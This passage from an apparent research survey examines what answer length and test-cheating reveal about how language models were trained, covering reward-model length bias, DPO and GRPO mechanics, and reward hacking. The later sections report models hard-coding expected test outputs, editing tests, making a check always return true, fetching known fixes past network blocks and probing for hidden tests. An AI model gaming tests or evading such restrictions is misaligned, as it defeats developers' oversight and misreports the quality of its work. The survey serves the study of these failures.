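An outsider can account for this by measuring unnecessary length instead of total length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) defines a minimal sufficient answer as the shortest response that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient. If the question is the boiling point of water at sea level, that answer is close to "100 °C", and a list of boiling points at five altitudes is excess. Models trained to be thorough for good reasons should produce less excess than models trained to give long answers, so excess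 length should have a higher likelihood ratio than a plain word count.

But even excess length doesn't show that the reward model was faulty. If the labelers liked the extra list, a reward model that scored it highly learned their taste accurately. The developer may also have wanted the assistant to satisfy that taste. The assistant's output is better evidence of whether the reward favored length than of whether anyone made a mistake.

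### Reward models after correction

Developers have known about length bias for years, and several now choose their preference data to counter it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. They generated an incorrect and a correct answer to each problem in a set of school math problems. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. They then had a language model expand the correct answers to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it has been expanded.

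None of the five reward models ignored length when scoring answers. The oldest, built on a network called DeBERTa, usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several of the newer ones sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one, which Fein and colleagues attribute to the developers overcorrecting.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the test. One of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still gave higher scores to longer answers on a broader benchmark (correlation 0.27). The longer answers there may have been better, or the model may treat length differently outside math.

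*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a published correction for length bias. With answers to all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models ended up penalizing length, three of them more strongly than they had favored or penalized it before. Reinforcement learning responds to differences between answers to the same prompt, so a developer could report that the bias was gone and still train an assistant to be too brief.

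### What a concise model reveals

A concise assistant may have been trained with a reward model that ignored length or penalized it. The reward model may also have favored length, with a separate penalty outweighing that preference.

These corrections make answer length weaker evidence for an outsider. In the invented numbers of the previous section, 10% of models trained with a length-biased reward model wrote short answers, compared with 40% of other models. Suppose that half of the developers with such a reward model add a length penalty, and that 60% of their models then write short answers. The share of short-answer models in the length-biased group rises from 10% to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%, and the likelihood ratio for short answers moves from 0.25 to 0.35 / 0.40, or about 0.88. An observer who initially thought a length-biased reward model was 50% likely would lower that to 47%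 after seeing short answers, instead of 20%. Long answers would also lose most of their value as evidence, with a ratio of 0.65 / 0.60, or about 1.08.

A length penalty may change more than length, though. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a current reward model and subtracted points for every token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because training against one bias pushed the model toward another.

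An assistant that is brief, overconfident and weak on open factual questions might therefore have been trained with a length penalty. But the experiment used one small model and one reward model, and a model can be overconfident for many other reasons.

Developers may not know what their corrections did. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere. The same corrected reward model can have either effect, depending on the reference model. To find out, a developer has to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure other habits as well as length. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference training, and none reported enough of these measurements to show that its correction had succeeded.

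## What else makes a model's output long, and can the causes be told apart?

A model can become wordy without a reward model, and even under a reward that ignores length. Its answers can grow longer because of direct training on preference pairs, the arithmetic of the reinforcement learning algorithm, the difficulty of the training problems or the examples it learned from.

### Direct preference optimization

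Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method by which Rafailov and colleagues trained directly on preference pairs. It minimizes

−log σ(β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. This makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones than they were under the reference model.

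In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) made the first study of DPO's effect on length. They trained a small model on two datasets in which the preferred answers were barely longer than the rejected ones. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a set of conversations from Anthropic, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

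A small difference in length can grow partly because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the total rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 4 for a 400-token answer. The same increase per token therefore lowers the loss more when the preferred answer is the longer one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes DPO's wordiness to a correlation between an answer's length and its implicit reward. Its correction produced answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. Park and colleagues also point to extrapolation. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and never scores new ones from the model, so training doesn't correct the model when its answers become longer than those in the data.

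Preference labels can still affect length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences with one trained on preferences from a rule that used the size of the model behind each answer as a guide to quality. The first wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Long answers from a DPO-trained model can therefore be evidence that the labels favored length, even though DPO uses no separate reward model.

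The strength of a preference in the labels is a poor guide to how much the model will change. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used about 31,000 judgments by 227 people, who favored longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally. When only one answer in a pair had one of these features, that answer won roughly 73% of the time. DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and a larger model's from 310 to 378. But the share of answers with Markdown, adjusted for length, rose only from 58% to 62% in the small model, which was within the variation between training runs. An outsider would have noticed the preference for length but missed the one for Markdown.

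Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the votes can't show whether labelers share a bias toward length or longer answers really are better, because both explanations predict exactly the same votes. Even a developer who has every label must decide how much of the preference to treat as a mistake.

Published corrections for DPO don't settle the direction of the effect either. Park and colleagues proposed subtracting α points from the reward for each token. When Ferrara and colleagues applied a mild version to the small model, its answers shrank to 311 tokens, but its implicit reward then favored shorter answers, much like the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalize verbosity. At the strength Park and colleagues had published, answers fell to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose to 70%. The correction from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference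 Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) left the small model's answers at 421 tokens, longer than with plain DPO.

### The optimizer

Reinforcement learning can lengthen answers even when the reward depends only on whether they are correct. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning models, has the model write a group of G answers to each question. A program scores them, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage Aᵢ of answer i is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving out the optional penalty for drift from the reference model, the loss is

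L = −(1/G) · Σ over i of (1/|yᵢ|) · Σ over t of min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ).

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability.

The factor 1/|yᵢ| affects output length because it weakens the training signal on each token of a longer answer. If two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and each has an advantage of −1, then apart from the factor 1/G, each token receives −1/100 = −0.01 in the short answer and −1/1,000 = −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. Correct answers have positive advantages, so training encourages each token more strongly in short answers than in long ones.

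Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this by removing the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math questions with the original loss and with the corrected one, which they call Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. With the original loss, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while the corrected loss limited their length and made wrong answers on test questions much shorter. The division therefore accounts for only part of the growth. Because the researchers removed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

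A developer can introduce this bias without knowing it. The textbook PPO formula doesn't divide by the length of the answer, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *RL in Name Only?* that the growth in length comes from training on wrong answers. Using an arithmetic game called Countdown, they trained one version of a small model only on its correct answers and another on both its correct and wrong answers. Wrong answers became much longer in the version trained on both, as they did under GRPO. In the version trained only on correct answers, correct and wrong answers stayed at similar lengths.

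The mechanism is in dispute. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer answer increases the number of terms in the sum as well as the divisor. In the example above, the terms for each wrong answer's tokens add up to −1 whatever its length. They attribute the growth in length to the token that ends an answer. A negative advantage makes that token less probable, so the model tends to continue where it previously stopped. This would happen with or without the division, which may be why answers also grew under Dr. GRPO.

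For PPO, their argument concerns the final reward. PPO compares the reward with a prediction of it, and passes the difference R backward through the answer, shrinking it by a factor λ at each step. If intermediate prediction errors are small, a token k steps before the end receives about R · λᵏ. These amounts add up to about R / (1 − λ), and averaging over T tokens gives

loss ≈ −R / (T · (1 − λ)).

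With the common setting λ = 0.95 and a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 1,000, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For a correct answer, R is positive and a shorter answer has the lower loss. The theorem only compares loss values, so experiments are needed to show whether training actually moves a model toward longer wrong answers.

Fatemi and colleagues ran that experiment on four olympiad problems that their model could never solve, so every attempt received a reward of −0.5, whatever its length. Answers grew longer as the loss fell. When they trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, again with a reward that didn't depend on length, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so when every answer fails identically, the advantage is 0 and only the penalty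 for drift from the reference model remains.

GSPO, a newer algorithm, can also push length down. It computes one probability ratio for a whole answer and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss. Answers grew with GRPO and steadily shrank with GSPO. According to the researchers, clipping removed more wrong answers than correct ones from the updates. That left mostly correct answers, for which dividing the loss by length favors brevity. When they multiplied each answer's loss by its length to cancel the division, two text models averaged 3,940 and 11,014 tokens, compared with 2,611 and 6,757 under GSPO.

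DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token of both wrong answers in the example gets the same weight. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared the two kinds of division in a common setup. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO produced wrong answers that were much longer than correct ones, and training became unstable. Training with GRPO was stable when they started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They attribute the difference to how much the lengths of answers to a single question varied early in training. The standard deviation was 110% of the mean in the Qwen model and 45% in the distilled one, so dividing by length produced more uneven weights in the Qwen model. The strength of the trace GRPO leaves therefore depends on the reference model.

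Batch size can also affect whether answers get longer or shorter during training. In early tests with DAPO's default settings, Nohara and colleagues had the model answer 512 questions at a time and updated it in batches of 32. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell. When they made the two batch sizes equal and kept the same reward, answers grew throughout training.

### Training problems, demonstrations and limits

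If longer reasoning is more often correct, a reward for correctness will favor length even when the algorithm has no flaw. This explained only part of the length in the DAPO-based experiments by Nohara and colleagues. On problems from AIME 2024, a math competition, a 4-billion-parameter model trained without a length penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5%. When trained with a suitable penalty, the same model averaged about 6,600 tokens and solved 24.7%. On the 2025 competition, which was harder for the models, accuracy kept rising with length over the whole range the researchers tried.

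The difficulty of the training problems can affect length more than the choice of algorithm does. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder math questions to the training data, GSPO began to lengthen answers instead of shortening them. Fatemi and colleagues shortened answers by further training two distilled DeepSeek models on only eight problems, which the models could sometimes solve. Average length over four tests fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 in the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 in the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, although on a set of 500 math problems it dropped by about three percentage points in each model. The reward covered only correctness and answer format, so a large drop in length between versions of a model does not prove that its developer added a length penalty.

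Training on long demonstrations, including those distilled from another model, can make a model wordy before reinforcement learning begins. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, reasoning length dipped slightly at the start of reinforcement learning and then rose slowly. The report attributes this to the earlier training stages, which had already taught the model to write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning.

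Developers can also score length openly, and the form of the penalty affects which answers shrink. One method that Nohara and colleagues tested gives each answer the reward

1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus β · length · max(accuracy, 1/G),

where accuracy is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and β now sets the strength of the length penalty. With β = 0.0001, a 5,000-token answer loses 0.45 points if the model solves the question 90% of the time, but only 0.05 if it solves it 10% of the time. Another method reduces the reward only for correct answers, depending on how long they are compared with other correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so that penalty gives the model no direct reason to fail more briefly.

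Other developers penalize only answers that approach a length limit. In the text experiments by Liu, Yin and colleagues, the penalty began at 28,672 tokens and reached 0.3 points at the maximum of 32,768.

A product may also offer a setting, applied after training, for how detailed answers should be. Like the system prompt, this setting can change length while the reward stays the same, so an outsider should measure length under each setting.

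### Measurements that separate the causes

A word count pools all of these causes, but more detailed measurements can separate some of them.

Reasoning models write out their working before the final answer. Labelers who compare final answers can teach a model to pad those answers, while a reward for correctness affects everything the model writes, most of which is working. Long final answers to simple questions therefore suggest a preference for length in the labels or reward model, while long working followed by a short answer suggests reinforcement learning on checkable tasks or long demonstrations. The optimizer experiments measured the length of whole responses, so they don't test this distinction. Some companies also hide or summarize the working, so outsiders can measure only the final answer and, where available, the number of hidden tokens.

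A difference in length between correct and wrong answers is weak evidence of GRPO, because such gaps are common. On the 500 math problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that the smaller distilled DeepSeek model averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong. Phi-4, which isn't a specialized reasoning model, averaged 529 and 1,107. Wrong answers tend to come from harder questions, which take more work whether or not the model succeeds. An outsider can remove this effect by asking the same question many times and comparing the lengths of the correct and wrong answers. Even then, a model that gets stuck repeating itself will produce long wrong answers, whichever algorithm trained it.

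Comparing answer lengths on easy and hard questions can also help separate the causes. A length penalty that grows with the model's accuracy on a question should shorten easy answers most, so that length rises steeply from easy to hard questions. A reward model that favors length should instead pad easy answers that needed only a line, making the rise shallower. But a well-trained model would write more on hard questions even without a penalty, so a steep rise suggests a penalty only if it is steeper than in similar models trained without one.

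A length cap used in training could affect how a model behaves near that limit. If a developer penalized answers above 28,672 tokens, many answers might end just below that length or conclude abruptly as they approached it. A cap without such a penalty may have neither effect. Nohara and colleagues capped every answer at 16,000 tokens during training and used no special penalty near the limit. In tests that allowed 32,000 tokens, some answers exceeded that allowance, and most of those also exceeded 64,000 when the researchers doubled it. A model that writes answers well beyond 16,000 tokens may therefore still have been trained with a 16,000-token cap.

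The table lists what each cause predicts. "Untested" marks predictions that follow from the mechanism but that these researchers did not measure.

| Cause | Predicted pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that favors length | Longer final answers, with padding on easy questions | Tested for overall length by Singhal and colleagues; untested for easy against hard questions |
| DPO on labels that favor length | Answers longer than those in the preference data, especially with a small β | Tested by Park and colleagues |
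| GRPO's division by length | Wrong answers keep growing after the reward levels off | Tested by Liu, Chen and colleagues, who also removed a second factor |
| PPO with negative final rewards | Growth on unsolvable problems, shrinkage on solvable ones | Tested by Fatemi and colleagues on a handful of problems |
| GSPO's clipping of whole answers | Answers shrink during training | Tested by Liu, Yin and colleagues; harder problems reversed it |
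| Harder training problems | Longer reasoning | Tested during training; untested as a way to identify the data from a finished model |
| Long demonstrations | Long reasoning before reinforcement learning starts | Consistent with *Olmo 3*; no comparison with short demonstrations |
| Penalty that grows with accuracy | Short answers to easy questions, long ones to hard questions | Tested for average length by Nohara and colleagues; untested for easy against hard questions |
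| Penalty near a token limit | Lengths bunch just below the limit | Untested |
| Product setting or system prompt | Length changes with the setting while the model stays the same | Untested here, but anyone who controls the setting can check it |

Many of the tested patterns are changes during training, which outsiders can see only if the developer releases intermediate versions or publishes the training curves. In a finished model, causes that push length in opposite directions may cancel out, so GSPO on hard problems and GRPO on easier ones could both end at an average of 5,000 tokens. Running each model several times on the same questions might distinguish them if their failed answers differ in length, but nobody has yet shown how often that test would identify the right algorithm.

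## Does hard-coding answers to tests show that a model was rewarded for passing them?

In the few pairs of models that researchers have compared, models cheated on tests more often after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. But most of these comparisons count several kinds of cheating together, and none isolates the effect of a unit-test reward. Special-casing is therefore moderate evidence that a developer rewarded passing tests, and weaker evidence of which tests the developer used or how it scored them.

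### How a lookup table earns full reward

Suppose a training task asks for a function that converts Roman numerals, and the model can see three tests. III should give 3, IX should give 9 and XIV should give 14. The model submits a lookup table:

```python
def roman(numeral):
    answers = {"III": 3, "IX": 9, "XIV": 14}
    return answers.get(numeral, 0)
```

Like the median function shown earlier, this one passes its visible tests without solving the problem. A real converter would also pass a fourth test checking that XL gives 40, but this function would fail it. If the reward depends only on the three visible tests, training makes both the hard-coded function and a real converter more probable. Awarding a point per passed test wouldn't help, since both pass all three.

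A developer can tell the two programs apart by running the fourth test during training and hiding it from the model. A lookup table earns a reward only if the model knows which answers to store, so frequent special-casing suggests that the model could see the tests or their expected outputs during training.

Training favors lookup tables on hard problems because the model seldom finds another program that passes. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, the model writes a lookup table in 1% of its attempts at any problem. It writes a real solution in 40% of attempts at an easy problem and 0.5% of attempts at a hard one. According to the formula for a fully trained model, training multiplies the probability of every passing program by exp(1 / β), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 148.

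| | Easy problem, before | Easy problem, after | Hard problem, before | Hard problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 40% | 97% | 0.5% | 23% |
| Lookup table | 1% | 2% | 1% | 46% |
| Failing program | 59% | 1% | 98.5% | 31% |

The same imbalance appears within a single round of GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If a lookup table is the only one of eight attempts that passes, its advantage is 2.65. If seven of the eight pass, its advantage is 0.38, so training encourages it a seventh as strongly. These calculations treat each problem separately, but a real model generalizes, so a habit rewarded on hard problems may spread to easier ones.

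### What developers saw in their own training runs

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, that the model sometimes returned expected test values directly when working as a coding agent, and sometimes edited the tests to match its code's output. This typically happened after several failed attempts at a general solution, particularly when the tests had conflicting requirements. The model often labeled the special case in a comment. Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

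Anthropic had better evidence for this than an outsider could get, because its automated classifiers had found the pattern in training transcripts. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use. Still, the card doesn't describe the reward or compare the model with one trained differently. Anthropic also reduced the behavior before launch, so users saw less of it than training had originally produced.

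OpenAI's researchers could read what their models wrote while reasoning during training. Rogero reprints excerpts from a 2025 study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. In one, the model writes that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns. It plans to special-case empty input to a particular class by returning success immediately, and concludes, "Let's hack." In another, it plans to disable a check by making a verification function always return true.

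These excerpts show which test the special case was meant to pass, which may not be clear from the finished code. But outsiders rarely see reasoning from training. Developers can lose this evidence too if they penalize models for stating plans to cheat, because models can learn to cheat without stating the plan.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, comes closest to a controlled comparison by a developer. Its comparison concerns training on real software projects. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually build such training tasks by restoring a public project to the version before a bug was fixed and asking an agent to fix the bug. Hidden tests determine the reward. An agent would struggle to write a lookup table without seeing the tests, but the correct fix already exists in later versions of the project.

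The Qwen team had removed the later versions and the links to online copies, but as training went on, the model learned to reconnect to GitHub or download the project's history with other commands. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a network tool such as git or curl, and had the system tell the model that the action was prohibited. In the run without this blocker, the model learned to retrieve the known fixes with various git commands as it became more capable. The team inspected the model's work under the blocker by hand and found that the cheating had effectively disappeared.

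This comparison supports the proposed mechanism, since the cheating grew when it could earn a reward and died out when it couldn't. But the report gives no cheating rate for either run, and the model cheated by fetching a known fix, not by special-casing tests.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reports a related result. Its developers blocked the same shortcut throughout training, and when they lifted the block during testing, the model's score fell slightly. They suggest that the model had never learned to use the shortcut well. They didn't train a second version without the block, so the experiment can't show how much practice with the shortcut would have helped.

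The kind of cheating also depends on what developers let the model access. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model copied a finished implementation from a leftover build folder during training, and in another case it found a fix in the project's history. If models repeat the cheats that training rewarded, special-casing would suggest that the tests were visible during training, and searching a project's history would suggest training on software tasks whose fixes could be recovered. No one seems to have tested this inference on models whose training environments are known.

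Overfitting to visible tests may be more common than tampering with them. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an automated review of agents on software tasks. The review flagged overfitting at a rate of 30% and tampering at 3.7%. It looked for behavior that could earn a reward without a proper fix, so the 30% isn't a count of confirmed cheating.

### Models before and after reinforcement learning

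Matched pairs provide better evidence of cause than developers' anecdotes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, but made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Each model worked as an agent on four kinds of tasks: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing a dataset from many files. Every task had an honest solution, but the agent could also find shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention.

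V3 used a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, don't overlap.

Both models were tested with the same tasks, tools and scoring, but their post-training differed. Supervised examples may have made V3 less likely to cheat, and R1-Zero had no such examples. The gap therefore measures the difference between two complete training procedures, and Thaman describes the comparison as observational. Other companies' models show similar gaps. OpenAI's GPT-4o used shortcuts in 0.9% of runs and its reasoning model o3 in 11.8%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. The models in each of these pairs differ in even more ways, including how capable they are.

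Thaman also reports that the gap between the DeepSeek models held in all four task families, but V3's reported rates for individual families, 0.4% to 0.8%, don't fit the sample sizes in the paper. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single shortcut would be 1.7% of the runs. Even if all 35 of a model's longer, chained runs also came from one family, one shortcut would be just over 1%. The overall gap is too large for this discrepancy alone to explain.

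The study provides less evidence about special-casing, which is only one of its six categories. R1-Zero mostly either skipped required steps, often by fabricating their results, or tampered with the evaluation. Special-casing was among the most common exploits only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a run fit several categories, special-casing was the last choice for the main label, so the published breakdown may understate how often it occurred.

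Thaman's harder versions of the tasks kept the same shortcuts but required more honest work. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every one of the 13 models had a higher cheating rate on the harder versions:

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Ratio between the two | 23 | 5.7 |

An observer trying to tell these two models apart would learn about four times as much from a cheat on a standard task as from one on a hard task. Models cheat more often on hard tasks, but even models with little reinforcement learning cheat on them.

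Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, a developer had trained the second model from the first with some form of reasoning training:

- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- the supervised and final versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think

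The researchers gave the models eight settings in which they could score highly by doing something their users or developers didn't intend. Two of these come close to a direct test of special-casing. The model had to solve a programming problem from the public collection LiveCodeBench, but the researchers had changed one unit test to expect a subtly wrong output. The model had three attempts, and after each one it saw the expected and actual output of every test. A correct program would fail the altered test, so the researchers counted a submission that passed every test as gaming.

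In all four pairs, the second model gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The coding settings also include a data-entry task in which a model could invent a summary of a missing article, so the 301% doesn't measure special-casing alone.

The larger rise in coding fits the idea that rewards for passing tests contributed, since all the later models had trained on checkable math and coding problems. But the models in each pair also differed in other ways. Some developers also used reward models on a broader set of tasks, and the final OLMo model was trained with direct preference optimization as well as reinforcement learning. The earlier OLMo model had already trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which may explain why that pair showed the smallest increase.

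Ability is another confound, because some of the earlier models struggled to make progress on complicated tasks such as data entry, and a model that can't get far enough to cheat will look honest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the gaming in frontier models came from cheats that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning such training produces.

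A rise of 301% means that gaming became about four times as likely, and a rise of 43% means about 1.4 times as likely. Using these as rough likelihood ratios, an observer who saw a 50% chance that a model had gone through this kind of training would raise it to 80% after seeing a coding cheat and to 59% after seeing another kind. An observer who started at 95%, which would be reasonable for a current coding model, would reach only about 99% after seeing a coding cheat. For such a model, the cheat is more useful for working out what sort of tests the developer used, which these pairs don't show.

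Reasoning effort also affects how often a model games its tasks. All six models that the researchers tested at both high and low effort did so more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. A comparison between two released models should therefore use similar reasoning settings as well as the same problems.

### Telling a cheat from a mistake

A program that fails on new inputs may simply have a bug, so researchers need another way to recognize special-casing. One option is to use coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, as ImpossibleBench does (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). Any program that passes must have exploited something, which makes cheating easy to count. But Thaman points out that this method doesn't show how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists.

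Another approach is to run tests that the model never saw. EvilGenie, by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), uses such held-out tests on ordinary programming problems, along with language models that read the code and judge whether it cheats. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure the difference between the two sets of tests directly:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

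If the held-out tests for the Roman numeral function contained only numerals outside its table, the function would pass 100% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones, a gap of 100 percentage points. The real converter would have no gap.

SpecBench applies this measure to 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the written specification already requires. In the most extreme example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

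The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. An outer program selected the candidate with the highest visible score, so it chose the lookup table. It made this choice after training, while the agent was in use. Hard-coded answers in a finished product may therefore reflect how someone deployed the model as well as how its developer trained it.

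Most large gaps between visible and held-out test scores came from less deliberate failures, such as features that didn't work together. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the code failed when a query needed several features at once. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that these failures were common and deliberate exploits were rare, so a large gap is not by itself evidence of special-casing.

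Showing the agent harder tests had mixed effects. When the researchers let it see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points when they showed it more tests. Someone still has to read the code to find out whether a model stored the answers or built something fragile. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues report that Gabor and colleagues found language-model judges better at detecting cheating than held-out tests.

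### Cheating rates in current models

Recent models still cheat often when researchers give them the opportunity. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card. When told not to cheat, they did so 37.5% and 20.0% of the time, respectively.

The evaluation group METR found a much higher rate for one of the same models, Opus 4.6, in early 2026. Rogero reports that the model attempted to cheat in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, often by trying to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. Rogero also describes a June 2026 audit in which the coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix bugs in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Cursor judged that 63% of the successful attempts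 had retrieved a known fix.

Some newer tests plant shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven frontier agents worked on small machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tentative results from an unfinished benchmark of similar traps. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest.

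| Model | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheating on impossible coding problems | 45.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating on impossible coding problems | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to cheat on early MirrorCode tasks | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Retrieved fixes, as a share of successful ones | 63% |
| Seven frontier agents | Reward hacking on machine-learning tasks | 57.1% |
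| Claude Opus 5.5 | Use of planted shortcuts | About 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Use of planted shortcuts | About 10% |

These rates can't be ranked because each comes from a different kind of opportunity. Opus 4.6 alone has rates of 45% and 80%. Only the first two rows come close to measuring special-casing, and even in those a model might pass an impossible test by editing the test instead of special-casing it.

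Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

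METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's ability. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate of cheating may not come entirely from training.

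Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero's survey, Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern except among Claude models. SpecBench showed the opposite, with smaller gaps for stronger models.

Differences between the measures may explain part of this disagreement. A more capable model is better at building a real database, which shrinks its SpecBench gap. Greater ability can't help a model solve an impossible problem honestly, but it may help the model find a way around the tests. Two released models could therefore cheat at different rates because they differ in ability, even if their developers used the same reward. An outsider can reduce this problem by choosing tasks that both models solve honestly about equally often when no shortcut is available, then adding a shortcut and comparing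 how often each model uses it.

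## What else makes a model cheat on tests, and what does the absence of cheating show?

Seeing a model special-case tests should barely change an observer's estimate of whether its developer rewarded it for passing tests, because nearly every developer of a frontier coding model probably rewards its models this way. Nobody seems to have published a count, but Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have all described such training.

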